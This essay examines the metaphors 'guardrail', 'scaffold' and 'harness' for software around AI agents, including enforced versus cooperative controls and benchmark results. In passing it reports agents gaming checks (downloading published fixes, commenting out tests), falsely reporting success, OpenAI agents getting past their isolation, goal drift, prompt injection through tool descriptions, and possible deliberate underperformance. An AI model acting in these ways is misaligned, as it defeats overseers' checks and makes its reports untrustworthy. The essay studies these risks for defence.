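Filters on a model's inputs and outputs can miss what an agent does. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* warns that "Tool parameters pass through unchecked" unless developers add further checks. Suppose the email assistant again sends the accounts to the wrong Jordan, then tells the user that it has sent them. The email is a set of parameters for the sending tool. A filter that checks only the final answer will miss the mistake, because the answer itself looks harmless.

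OpenAI gives a similar warning about systems where several agents share the work. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put a check beside any tool that changes something. AWS shows developers how to add a check that can cancel a tool call before it runs. But a check for offensive text or personal information still wouldn't show whether the assistant had the right Jordan.

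AWS has a separate product, Policy, for deciding which calls an agent may make at all. AWS announced its release in March in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Policy works in a gateway between the agent and its tools. Once an administrator attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call it receives unless a rule permits it. The email assistant's operator could use such a rule to keep mail inside the firm.

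AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (2026) says a designer "must treat the LLM as an untrusted actor" because a model's decisions are unpredictable and attackers can influence them. In one example, a shop's rule allows a bulk discount only for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a login record that the model can't alter, but the quantity comes from the model's request. The rule will reject a quantity of 12. It would presumably accept a false quantity of 60, because it checks the number against the 50-item minimum and not against the customer's order.

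The people who write the rules can also make mistakes. In another of AWS's examples, a shop blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition goods, and somebody then changes the block to apply only to orders of more than 200 items. The new rule looks stricter because it has an extra condition, but an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule refused, now gets the discount. AWS wrote the rules in Cedar, a language simple enough for a program to analyse mathematically, and its analysis tool reports that the new rule allows more than the old one.

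AWS uses "Guardrails" for filters and "Policy" for an enforced control aimed at a model it distrusts. This is weak evidence that "guardrail" is too gentle a word for a barrier against a suspect, because "policy" was already an ordinary word for access rules and AWS doesn't explain the choice. AWS's customers don't keep the two names separate. *Cedar policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* (Conijn, 2026) calls the Policy rules "deterministic, auditable guardrails".

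The products have begun to overlap too. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes a feature that lets a policy use a guardrail's score. The guardrail scores content for, say, violence, and the policy blocks the call if the score is too high. The gateway applies the policy every time, but the score is still a filter's estimate and may be wrong.

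### The debate at dxw

Staff at dxw, a digital consultancy, argued on Slack about whether to stop using the word "guardrails" with clients. The company's *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* sets out both sides.

Those who wanted to drop the word said a real guardrail is solid and fairly predictable, and when it fails, people can usually see where it broke. An AI guardrail may be a sternly worded prompt, or a second model that checks the first. In their view, such a guardrail "doesn't enforce a hard stop; it's asking the AI to behave". Clients might conclude that what they feared could not happen, when nobody knew how likely it was. These staff already discussed threats, costs and acceptable risks with clients for ordinary software, and saw no reason to treat AI differently.

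Their colleagues answered that real guardrails fail too. People climb over balcony railings, and motorway barriers corrode or give way in a crash. Barriers have improved over the years, and AI guardrails may too. They also said the word had already spread through AI, law and politics, so a campaign against it would probably be wasted effort. Everyone agreed that clients needed an honest account of the risks whichever word the company used.

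Highway practice supports the word's defenders on one point, because engineers never promised a hard stop and designed some barriers to let a car through. Political usage also supports them, since someone who has spent years hearing about guardrails made of norms and self-restraint may not picture a steel barrier when a supplier uses the word.

The critics have the better argument about testing. Engineers crash vehicles into a barrier at a known speed before they approve it, so they can say under what conditions it should hold. Someone who writes a strict prompt usually can't say when it will work. Filters are easier to measure than prompts, and in February 2025 Guardrails AI launched a benchmark comparing 24 filters. But unlike a driver, who hits a barrier once and by accident, an attacker can keep rewording a message until a filter lets it through.

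The complaint about prompts also applies more to everyday use of the word "guardrail" than to the products. Most of what the four companies sell as guardrails is filtering, and a filter can block an answer whether or not the main model follows its instructions. The critics' other example, one model checking another, is exactly how OpenAI's homework check works. That check depends on the second model's judgement rather than on the support agent following instructions.

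Neither side at dxw described a client whom the word had misled. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski come closer to doing so in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*. They report that companies often treat guardrails as their main protection instead of a backup, and that people who discuss them often misunderstand what they cover. For example, a chatbot can give plausible but wrong medical advice without using any banned word. Burt and his co-authors work for Luminos.AI, a vendor that may benefit if readers decide that filters aren't enough, and they name no company that made the mistake. They also define guardrails as filters from the start, so the misunderstanding they describe could persist even if guardrails were called something else.

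### Would a leash be better?

Law professor Cary Coglianese and computer scientist Colton Crum object to the word "guardrail" for a different reason in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), a paper on regulation. American politicians were already using the word by then. Coglianese and Crum quote Senator Chuck Schumer on "government-imposed guardrails" in 2023 and Senator Elizabeth Warren's "we need guardrails" in 2024.

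To Coglianese and Crum, a regulatory guardrail is a fixed rule that specifies what a developer may do or what result a product must achieve. Highway engineers can put up a barrier because they know where the road goes, but regulators don't know how AI will develop, since it changes quickly and its uses range from film recommendations to self-driving cars. A fixed rule may also fail to prevent the harm it targets. If a law forbids developers to use race as a variable, a model can still learn to discriminate by using postal codes, and the ban may make it harder for developers to find and correct the problem.

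Their main objection to the image is that a guardrail, once in place, protects people "without any further human involvement", so they think the word suggests that the job is finished when a regulator has written the rule. They would rather regulators required companies to keep AI on a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects the neighbours only while somebody holds it.

The policy behind this image is called management-based regulation. The law requires each company to work out how its product could do harm, plan how to prevent it, monitor the results and keep revising the plan. Regulators or outside auditors check that it does so. Governments already use this approach for food safety and toxic pollution, where factories differ too much for one set of detailed instructions to suit them all. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution and less foodborne illness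 under such rules. They add that success is not guaranteed, because companies may only "go through the motions" unless somebody audits them.

This is a reasonable case for a kind of regulation, but it doesn't depend on the guardrail metaphor. The claim about the metaphor itself is weaker. Real guardrails need inspection and repair, and drivers keep steering on roads that have them. Lozada did find the same passivity in the word, which suggests that some people naturally read it that way. But Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger used it for arrangements that leave people free to decide, so not everyone does.

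Coglianese and Crum's own survey of the law also counts against the idea that the word determines the design. They find that the European Union's AI Act bans a few uses outright but mostly handles risky systems by requiring a "continuous iterative process" of risk management. They call this a leash and complain that people keep calling such measures guardrails. If they are right about the label, talk of guardrails did not stop lawmakers from requiring continuing oversight.

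The leash metaphor also assumes that the holder is paying attention. Coglianese and Crum describe the death of a woman whom a self-driving car hit in Arizona in 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't work out what she was. A human driver was there to take over, and so was holding the leash, but was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum could answer that they want the company to hold the leash, and they suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night. That might well have saved her, but a test done months in advance is more like putting up a barrier than holding a leash.

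The leash metaphor also depends on the dog being weaker than its owner. Coglianese and Crum recommend a sturdier leash for a German shepherd than for a Cavapoo, a small crossbreed, and a very strong one for a dog that has been aggressive before. They distinguish dogs trained to bite from dogs that are badly trained and dogs that refuse to obey. They don't discuss a dog that can pull its owner down the street, which a stronger leash wouldn't prevent. If AI agents overpower the people supervising them, it will most likely be through speed and numbers. The July 2026 incident that METR investigated involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents, too many for any one person to control.

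The leash metaphor does make one of the four questions easier to answer, namely who is responsible when something goes wrong. If a dog bites someone, people hold the person with the leash responsible. If a car crashes through a guardrail, the driver, the road authority or the manufacturer could be to blame. Saying "our guardrails failed" about an AI product leaves responsibility just as unclear.

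Coglianese and Crum accept that the two approaches can work together. A company on a leash would presumably install guardrails of its own, and a law might still require a chatbot to mention a crisis line when someone asks about self-harm. The email assistant's operator could block all outside addresses and also have an employee read the sent mail. The block would work even at night, when nobody is watching. It wouldn't stop the accounts from going to the wrong Jordan in the firm's own sales department, but the employee could notice that mistake.

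## Scaffold: support for a learner or a building

Builders put up a scaffold to reach parts of a building they can't reach from the ground, and take it down when they finish. Engineers install sandboxes and guardrails to limit damage, whereas a scaffold is mainly for getting something built. People who call the software around a model a scaffold are usually thinking about what the model can't yet do by itself.

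Psychologists had already borrowed the word for a similar purpose. *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) describes an adult helping young children put together a wooden pyramid puzzle. It defines scaffolding as help that lets a child or novice do something "which would be beyond his unassisted efforts". The tutor takes over the parts that are too hard so that the child can concentrate on the rest. The tutor might also help by getting the child interested, reducing the number of choices, keeping the goal in view, pointing out what matters, controlling frustration or demonstrating a solution.

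The comparison with building was never exact. Stone (1998) points out in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding* that builders need the same scaffold again for the next similar building, but a child who has understood the puzzle should need less help next time. Changing what the child understood mattered more to the tutor than finishing the pyramid.

Stone also describes a 1978 experiment by Wood and two other co-authors that tested whether help works better when it fits the child's need. They divided 32 three-year-olds into four groups. In the first group, the experimenter adjusted how explicit the help was based on how the child had done with the previous piece of the puzzle. Another group always got the most explicit help, and a third alternated between the most and least explicit help regardless of how the children were doing. The first group did best when the children later worked alone. But nobody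 had measured beforehand how well the children could do the puzzle, so the result is ambiguous.

Later writers made the withdrawal of help an explicit part of the idea. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, describes how educators merged the 1976 paper with Lev Vygotsky's theory about the tasks a child can do with help but not alone, producing a model of support and "gradual release". Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, credits a 1989 paper by Collins, Brown and Newman with the term "fading" for a tutor's gradual withdrawal. Pea, who had been a doctoral student in Bruner's laboratory, thought fading was essential. If the support stays, he wrote, the person and the tools are doing the task together, which he called "distributed intelligence" rather than scaffolding.

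Most of the software around an AI model isn't a scaffold by Pea's definition. A model's weights don't change while it works, so help with one task doesn't teach it to do the next one alone. When engineers remove some of the support, it is usually because a developer has trained a better model. Developers also train models with the surrounding software in place, which is a little more like tutoring. But *Agent Harness*, an online engineering guide, warns that such a model may perform worse if somebody then changes its tools, a kind of dependence that a tutor would regard as a failure.

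### Scaffolds in tests of dangerous abilities

It is unclear who first used "scaffold" for software around a language model. The introductory site AISafety.info suggests *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) as an early use. PromptChainer was a visual tool for linking prompts so that the output of one became the input of the next. However, its "scaffolds" helped the person designing the chain, who had to learn what the model could do and track down errors. Programmers also used the word for the standard starter code that some tools generate. By April 2023, when programs such as AutoGPT had made simple agents popular, people were writing about "scaffolded" language models in the present sense.

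Safety evaluators particularly needed such software. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), at METR, studied whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. They built four simple agents out of language models and tools, and called the software around the model a "scaffolding program". A model that can only produce text can't copy itself to another computer, so a test without tools would have revealed little. An agent that fails in one scaffold might also succeed in a better one, and Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results put no upper limit on a model's risk. AISafety.info similarly recommends using scaffolds in safety tests because users will try to make a released model more powerful, so evaluators should try first.

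*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much such additions improve a model's performance. It defines scaffolding as programs that structure a model's reasoning and the flow of information between copies of it. Its measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with computation C scores 40 percent on a test, or 55 percent with a scaffold. If an unscaffolded model would need 5C to score 55 percent, the gain is 5.

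One scaffolded agent, LATS, had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test but used about 80 times as much computation to answer. Davidson and colleagues had too little data to calculate a gain for two other scaffolds. They ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. But because outsiders can make such improvements cheaply after a model's release, they suggested that developers keep a "safety buffer" by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous.

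"Scaffold" suits this work because it implies that the model's shortcomings come from a lack of skill. The tutor in 1976 could assume that the child wanted to finish the pyramid, or could be coaxed into wanting to. Kinniment and colleagues said explicitly that they were testing a model's ability, not its inclination. They also kept the person who reviewed the agent's actions separate from the scaffolding. But even a test of ability depends on the model trying, and better tools might not reveal that a model was deliberately doing badly.

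In terms of the four questions, someone who calls software a scaffold doubts the model's competence but not its intentions. The scaffold protects the task and works only if the model uses it. If the scaffold is inadequate, its builder is responsible.

### How much of a score belongs to the model?

Evaluators worry that they will underestimate a model if their own scaffold is poor. METR (2026) checked for this by comparing its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, whose makers had optimised them for their own models. METR's simplest scaffold, ReAct, is the basic agent loop. In the more elaborate Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The program then carries out the highest-rated action.

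Neither commercial product clearly outperformed the scaffold it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5 percent. METR cautioned that its versions of the products were rough and that people normally use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

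In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) examined what else changes when the same model runs in different software. They ran two models in three open-source systems, which they called both harnesses and scaffolds. Each combination of model and system attempted the same 50 command-line tasks once, with a limit of 15 minutes per task. The researchers calculated tokens per solved task by dividing all the tokens a combination used, including those used on failed tasks, by the number of tasks it solved.

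| System | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tasks solved | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: tasks solved | MiniMax M2.5: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose but took only slightly more turns, so each turn must have involved far more text. Part of the gap may come from how the systems count tokens. The totals for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK include text that the provider had stored from earlier turns, while Goose reports a single total that can't be broken down. Stored text is also cheap (Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for it), so OpenCode's bill need not be 40 times as large. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) priced their own runs of other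 models. On some models, the most expensive system cost less than 10 percent more than the cheapest, and on another it cost three to four times as much.

The differences in tasks solved ranged from 0 to 8 percentage points. Eight points is only four tasks out of 50, and Vats and Golev acknowledged that most of the differences could be due to chance. Their breakdown of outcomes gives slightly fewer solved tasks for four of the six combinations, which would make the largest gap 10 points.

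Neither model's results show how much a score varies between identical runs, because those tests ran each combination of model and system only once. Liu and Han tested seven models in three systems on a standard set of software repairs and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching systems changed about 13 percent of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same system. The choice of model mattered far more. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 in every system, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 10 to 15.

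A large gap between models is therefore probably due to the models. If two models are three points apart, and each ran once in a different system, the ranking is very weak evidence of which is better. Similar averages can also hide real effects. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the others with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had reached a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it beat one of the others by 14 points. *Harness or Model?* (2026) found almost no average difference between Anthropic's own system and a neutral one on Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's was 9 points behind on tasks in existing code and almost 24 ahead on contest problems.

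The sandbox affects the score too. In early runs, Liu and Han's agents had web access, and they downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71 percent of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network.

When a user is deciding how far to rely on an agent, how it fails may matter more than its score. With both models, Vats and Golev found that Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenCode tended to run out of time, and only OpenHands-SDK submitted plausible but wrong solutions, six with one model and eight with the other. Users might therefore judge the same model, MiniMax, to be honest about its limits if they tried it in Goose and overconfident if they tried it in OpenHands-SDK.

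### Which parts can come down

Because a scaffold is temporary, one might expect engineers to remove the software around a model as models improve. Some evidence suggests they can remove aids to memory and planning. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested software that shortened old tool results as the context filled up and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a context of only 20,480 tokens, the software raised complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a much larger context, results with and without the software were close on two of three benchmarks.

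Anthropic's engineers have removed an aid of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so they added software that cleared the context and let it start again. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) calls the resets "dead weight". Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the general point that such software rests on assumptions about what Claude can't do, and that these assumptions can go out of date.

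The same reasoning doesn't apply to a permission check. The email assistant's operator blocks outside addresses because the model might misread a request, follow a stranger's instructions or pursue a goal nobody asked for. A more capable model will probably misread fewer requests, but it could also do more damage if deceived, and it might be better at getting around the block. In July 2026, skilled OpenAI agents got past their isolation.

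Even if a better model makes mistakes less often, its users may give it more to do. Suppose the assistant sends 200 emails a day and picks the wrong recipient once in every 1,000, which is one misdirected email every five days on average. If a new model makes this mistake a tenth as often, there will be one every 50 days. But if the firm then has the assistant send 2,000 emails a day, there will again be one every five days. Whether to drop the check depends on how often emails are misdirected and how much harm each one does, and a coding benchmark measures neither.

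*Agent Harness* separates the two kinds of software. It expects future models to take over planning and checking their own work, but says that approval logic and authorisation decisions "must never live inside the model prompt". However, it describes a stage at which an agent may take low-risk actions without asking. It allows a move up a stage only when tests show that the simpler arrangement isn't enough for the job, whereas a tutor would wait until the learner had improved.

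Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* is less consistent. It defines the harness as "software scaffolding" and includes guardrails in it. It recommends asking the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse, such as calls to outside services, so it evidently doesn't advise engineers to remove every check. Yet it ends by advising them to prune "structure or boundaries" over time by asking what they can stop doing. A reader who took that sentence literally would apply the same test to a memory aid and a security boundary.

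None of these documents reports anyone removing a permission check because a model had improved. The nearest case is a mode of Claude Code that still checks each command, but relies on a second Claude to judge whether it is safe. Anthropic says this can reduce the need for special-purpose tools with their own checks, though only on tasks where users trust the general direction of the work.

Removing an aid can also accidentally weaken a check. Anthropic recommends giving Claude a general tool for running commands, because Claude understands it well and can combine steps by itself. If Claude has a separate tool for sending email, the operator's software receives the recipient's address in a labelled field and can compare it with a list. With only the general tool, Anthropic points out, the software receives a line of text in the same form for every action, and must determine from that text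 whether Claude is about to send an email outside the firm.

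## Harness: from draught animals to agent software

Many engineers call the software around a model a harness instead of a scaffold, and some use both words for the same program, as in the ICML comparison of coding agents. A literal scaffold stands next to a building that doesn't move, whereas a harness goes on an animal that is stronger than its driver and could run off with the cart.

*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the word with dates from the Online Etymology Dictionary and the Oxford English Dictionary. The Old French *harneis* meant armour and other equipment for war. It entered English around 1300 for a knight's fighting gear, and by the early fourteenth century people also used it for the straps that join a draught animal to a cart. The figurative verb, as in harnessing the wind, dates from the 1690s. According to *Agent Harness in 2026* (Suedbroecker), the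 Cambridge Dictionary still includes both the noun, meaning equipment for holding, connecting or controlling something, and the verb, which can mean controlling something in order to use its power.

Macedo finds one idea in all these senses of "harness": "take a brute force and channel it safely to produce work". Armour doesn't really fit that idea, because it protected the person wearing it, as a climber's harness does today. A cart horse's harness benefits somebody else, and engineers who talk about agents nearly always use the word in this sense.

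### Test harnesses and evaluation harnesses

Software testers used harnesses long before language models existed. A test harness is a set of scripts that runs a piece of code under controlled conditions, with stand-ins for the other parts of the system. To test a function that sends invoices, for example, a harness might supply a fake mail server, invent a customer and check what the function tried to send. Macedo thinks this term already carried the horse metaphor. He cites a testers' glossary for the term's meaning, but offers no evidence that whoever coined it was thinking of horses.

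AI researchers then built evaluation harnesses, which run a model or an agent through a fixed set of tasks and score the results. Macedo's main historical claim is that these older harnesses measure a run from outside, while an agent harness intervenes during it. An agent harness can block a command, retry a failed step or check a result before the agent continues. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as one of direction, because an evaluation harness wraps an agent to test it, while an agent harness wraps a model to make it act.

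The contrast in timing is less sharp than Macedo makes it, because a test harness also controls a running program, as he acknowledges elsewhere. The difference in purpose seems firmer. If the test harness for the invoice function breaks, the tester learns nothing but customers still get their invoices, whereas the work stops if an agent harness breaks. A tester can therefore assume a program is faulty until tests show otherwise, while someone who builds an agent harness also needs the model to do useful work.

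### How "harness engineering" spread

In 2025, writers were using "harness" for Anthropic's agent software. PromptLayer's *Building Agents with Claude Code's SDK*, published that September, referred to "the same agentic harness that powers Claude Code", and Anthropic's documentation uses almost the same phrase. Suedbroecker lists a November 2025 post by Anthropic with advice on harnesses for long-running agents. According to *Harness Engineering for Language Agents* (2026), Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) treated "agent harness" and "scaffold" as two names for whatever lets a model work as an agent.

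The longer phrase, "harness engineering", appeared on 5 February in *My AI Adoption Journey*. Hashimoto (2026) wrote that he had started using it for his habit of taking the time, whenever an agent made a mistake, to make sure the agent never repeated it. He didn't know whether the industry already had a term for this and offered to switch if it did.

Hashimoto's solutions were to add lines to AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that coding agents read when they start, and to provide tools, such as a screenshot script, that let the agent check whether it had gone wrong. He reported that the added lines had almost completely stopped the bad behaviour. Written instructions are good enough for an agent that keeps running the wrong command. But they are a cooperative control, and a screenshot script is an aid, so neither would stop an agent that ignored them.

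Six days later OpenAI put the phrase in a headline. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) described a team that built a product of about a million lines without writing any code by hand. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, noticed that the article used "harness" only once after its title, and suspected the term was an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto. That one use, "evaluation harnesses" in a list of things the agents had written, has the older sense. Böckeler liked the word anyway, and joked that it was only two weeks old and that somebody would soon apply it to a single-prompt code reviewer.

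Accounts soon differed on who coined the phrase. Osmani (2026) says in *Agent Harness Engineering* that it was coined by Vivek Trivedy of LangChain, which makes software for building agents. Barbaste and colleagues say that Hashimoto used it first and Trivedy then defined it, which fits the dates better. By August, Suedbroecker had found OpenAI, IBM, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft all using "harness" for agents, with similar meanings but no common standard. Google has since published its own guide, *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*.

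### Agent = Model + Harness

On 10 March, in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Trivedy (2026) gave the definition that most people now repeat: "Agent = Model + Harness". Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI engineer, had written nearly the same thing in February, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Trivedy defines the harness as all the code, configuration and logic in a working agent other than the model, including system prompts, tools, sandboxes and the scripts that run automatically at fixed points.

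The formula is a reminder that the model doesn't deserve all the credit. Trivedy reports that his team's coding agent rose from the top 30 to the top 5 on the Terminal Bench 2.0 benchmark when the team changed only the harness. But defining the harness as everything except the model groups very different things together. Arize's *What is an agent harness?* objects to an article that quoted Trivedy's slogan and called LangGraph a harness, when LangGraph is a framework for building agents.

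The mixture is a more serious problem for questions of trust. Under Trivedy's definition, the email assistant's harness includes both the written rule against outside mail and the software that blocks outside addresses. If the operator announces an improved harness, the user can't tell whether the software now enforces a new restriction or the assistant has only been given new written instructions.

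In May, Hugging Face proposed a narrower meaning for "harness". In its glossary, scaffolding is what the model works from, such as its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the format for its answers. The harness is the running program that calls the model, handles the tool calls and controls when the process stops. This comes close to separating cooperative controls from enforced ones, because instructions work only through what the model reads, while the program can block a call. But Hugging Face drew the distinction because people who train models need to discuss the two parts separately. It accepted that makers of products call the whole thing a harness.

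Other writers divide the software differently. Chua defined the harness as "the collection of instructions and tools", which is roughly what Hugging Face calls scaffolding. Barbaste and colleagues treat the two words as near-synonyms. When they distinguish them, they put the loop in the scaffold and call the finished product that contains it the harness. In Anthropic's account of Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents, the sandbox is a separate component.

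| Source | The loop that calls the model | Written instructions | The sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivedy | Harness | Harness | Harness |
| Hugging Face | Harness | Scaffolding | Not assigned |
| Barbaste and colleagues | Scaffold, inside the harness | Harness | Harness |
| Anthropic, on Managed Agents | Harness | Not assigned | Separate |

Dividing the harness more finely doesn't necessarily separate what the model is asked to do from what it is prevented from doing. *Harness Engineering for Language Agents* splits the harness into control, agency and runtime, but its control layer contains both system instructions and permission policies.

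### Macedo's four conditions

Macedo wanted a definition that would settle particular cases. On his account a system is an agent harness if, and only if, it meets four conditions while the agent is running:

1. It runs a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result, and the next step depends on what it observed.
2. It gives the model tools that can change something outside, such as a file, and not merely read it.
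3. It selects what enters and leaves the context according to the task. Cutting off old text when the context is full doesn't count.
4. It has at least one control that works whether or not the model chooses to cooperate.

These conditions exclude autocomplete that suggests the rest of a line of code, because it has no loop and changes nothing itself. They also exclude a pipeline that always retrieves, generates and formats in that order, and an evaluation harness, because it leaves the agent's step-by-step decisions to the system under test. All six coding agents that Macedo checked met the conditions, but he picked them because they were known to be harnesses, and he admits that the result shows little.

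Barbaste and colleagues, who adopt the core of Macedo's definition, include a harder case among the harnesses they studied. Mini-SWE-Agent, which has only about 100 lines of code, keeps its entire history in the context and selects nothing, so it seems to fail the third condition. Its only safety measures are limits on cost and on the number of steps, which satisfy the fourth.

### A control the model can't decline

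The fourth condition came from a common failure, in which an agent meets an obstacle and falsely reports success. Engineers tend to respond by rewording the prompt. Macedo regards a polite instruction as the weakest control and wants ordinary code to check the agent's claim against the facts.

In the email assistant, a system prompt that forbids outside mail would not meet the condition, because it works only if the model follows it. Code that logs each email the assistant sends needs no cooperation from the model, but Macedo says that logging fails too, because it doesn't alter the course of the run. His condition therefore also requires the control to change what happens, although his wording leaves this out. A cap on tool calls meets both requirements. If the operator sets it at 50, the program refuses the fifty-first call regardless of what the model outputs.

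Macedo doesn't apply that second requirement evenly. He accepts Aider, a coding agent, because it saves every change in a version-control system, where people can inspect and undo it. But saving a change doesn't alter the run either; somebody has to reverse it later. Perhaps he would answer that version control, unlike a log, lets people restore a file. That distinction is fair for code, but it doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

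His smallest example of a harness is a loop that reruns a project's tests at every step and accepts the work only when they pass. This check doesn't rely on the model's claims, but the model may still be able to tamper with it. Osmani describes an agent that submits a change with one of the tests commented out, so the computer skips that test and the rest could all pass. To make the check independent of the model, the operator would have to keep the tests somewhere the agent can't edit them.

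Osmani responds to that agent's mistake in three ways. He adds a rule to AGENTS.md against commenting out tests, has a script search each change for skipped tests before the agent can save it, and tells a second agent to reject any change that contains them. The rule is a cooperative control, the script is an enforced control, and the second agent is a filter. Osmani says scripts of this kind separate "I told the agent to do X" from "the system enforces X". But Git, the usual version-control program, lets anyone who saves a change skip such a script by adding an option to the command, so the script is an enforced control only if the agent can't use that option.

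Macedo also distinguishes harnesses from guardrails, which he says are the two terms people in the subject confuse most. Guardrails limit an agent and are one part of the harness. The harness as a whole enables the agent, for instance by managing its memory and retrying failed steps. His guardrails include spending limits and blocked commands, so he uses the term more broadly than companies, which mostly sell filters under that name. He classifies a component by asking whether it limits the agent or helps it.

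A harness often both restrains an agent and helps it finish its work. Lopopolo's team wrote automatic checks that reject code which breaks the project's structure, and put instructions for fixing the problem in the error messages. Lopopolo credits such limits with making the agents faster, writing that "the constraints are what allows speed without decay".

### The horse and its driver

In Macedo's version of the metaphor, the model is the horse, the task is the cart and the harness is the tack. The horse is distrusted only because it is strong and may panic and bolt. It has nowhere it particularly wants to go, just as Macedo describes the model as "brute force with no direction of its own". The harness protects the driver, the load and people in the road. It works partly by force and partly through training, since reins are of little use on a horse that never learned to respond to them.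 If there is an accident, people hold the driver responsible.

An agent can go wrong without bolting like a frightened horse. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* lists "goal-pursuit drift" as a risk. An agent may carry on after the operator's intentions have changed, or after reaching a point where it needed explicit approval. It may be working competently towards something nobody wants any more, and a builder watching for wild behaviour could easily miss it.

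The image of a harnessed animal also leaves out strangers. Only the driver holds the reins, whereas anyone who writes to the email assistant's user can put words into the assistant's context. The harness itself may also bring in hostile text. Osmani points out that the descriptions of an agent's tools go into its prompt, so a malicious tool can insert instructions before the user types anything. He calls these descriptions "trusted text", which is accurate in the security sense.

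Ownership is also simpler with a horse than with an AI agent. The email assistant's model comes from a developer, the harness may come from the operator, and the user gives the orders. With Claude Code or Codex, one company makes both the model and the harness. According to Chua, OpenAI trains its Codex models with the harness present, so the models are partly shaped to fit it.

### One harness for pulling and stopping

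A driver uses a harness both to have a horse pull a load and to stop it. People writing about AI agents almost immediately emphasized different purposes. Böckeler liked "harness" as a word for whatever keeps agents "in check". Three weeks later, Trivedy wrote that harness engineering turns models into "work engines".

A driver who neglects the reins is likely to be in the crash, but a software team may be judged on how many tasks its agent completes while somebody else is harmed by a leak. Trivedy's *Better Harness* describes "hill-climbing", in which a team improves a harness step by step and uses evaluation scores to tell whether a change helped. The safety of this method depends on what the scores measure.

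Suppose the operator tests the email assistant on 200 messages and scores the share it handles correctly. With no block on outside addresses, it gets 170 right, or 85 percent. In two of the 30 failures, it sends confidential files to strangers. The block prevents both leaks, but it also stops eight good replies to customers. The score falls to 162, or 81 percent, because a prevented leak still counts as a failed task. A team that kept whatever raised the score would remove the block. For the block to raise the score, the team would have to deduct the value of more than four correct messages for each leak.

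Barbaste and colleagues provide some evidence that benchmarks don't reward restraint. They read the source code of eleven coding agents, about four million lines in all. According to the developers' own figures, Mini-SWE-Agent scores in the same range on a standard set of software repairs as systems a thousand times its size. The developers used different models at different times, so the comparison is loose. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that safety, recovery from errors, cost management and similar features distinguish the large systems, not the number of tasks they complete.

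The same finding counts against the simple version of the worry, because the companies built those safety features anyway. Codex has policy rules, a model that reviews requests for approval, and sandboxes for three operating systems. Something besides benchmark scores must have persuaded OpenAI to build them, perhaps its customers or its own security staff. Eight of the systems also appeared in an April edition of the study, and by July, rules for the agents' behavior were moving from prompts into configuration. That may be a move from cooperative to enforced controls, although a setting restrains an agent only if some code acts on it.

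Lopopolo's account gives more detail about a single team and has evidence for both sides. The team wanted to produce software quickly and had few checks that could hold up a change, on the grounds that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo accepts that this would be irresponsible for a team whose agents produced less. People could review the changes but didn't have to. When Codex struggled, the engineers worked out which tool or guardrail was missing and had Codex write it, so the agent made part of its own harness. Böckeler complained that the article included little about verifying that the product did what it should.

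But the team also reports that when written guidance didn't work, it turned the rule into code. It did this to increase output, since agents that can't break a project's structure leave less to clean up. The same design served both productivity and restraint. The two are more likely to conflict when a limit protects an outsider, such as the customer whose accounts the email assistant might leak. The product in Lopopolo's account was internal, used mostly by OpenAI's own staff.

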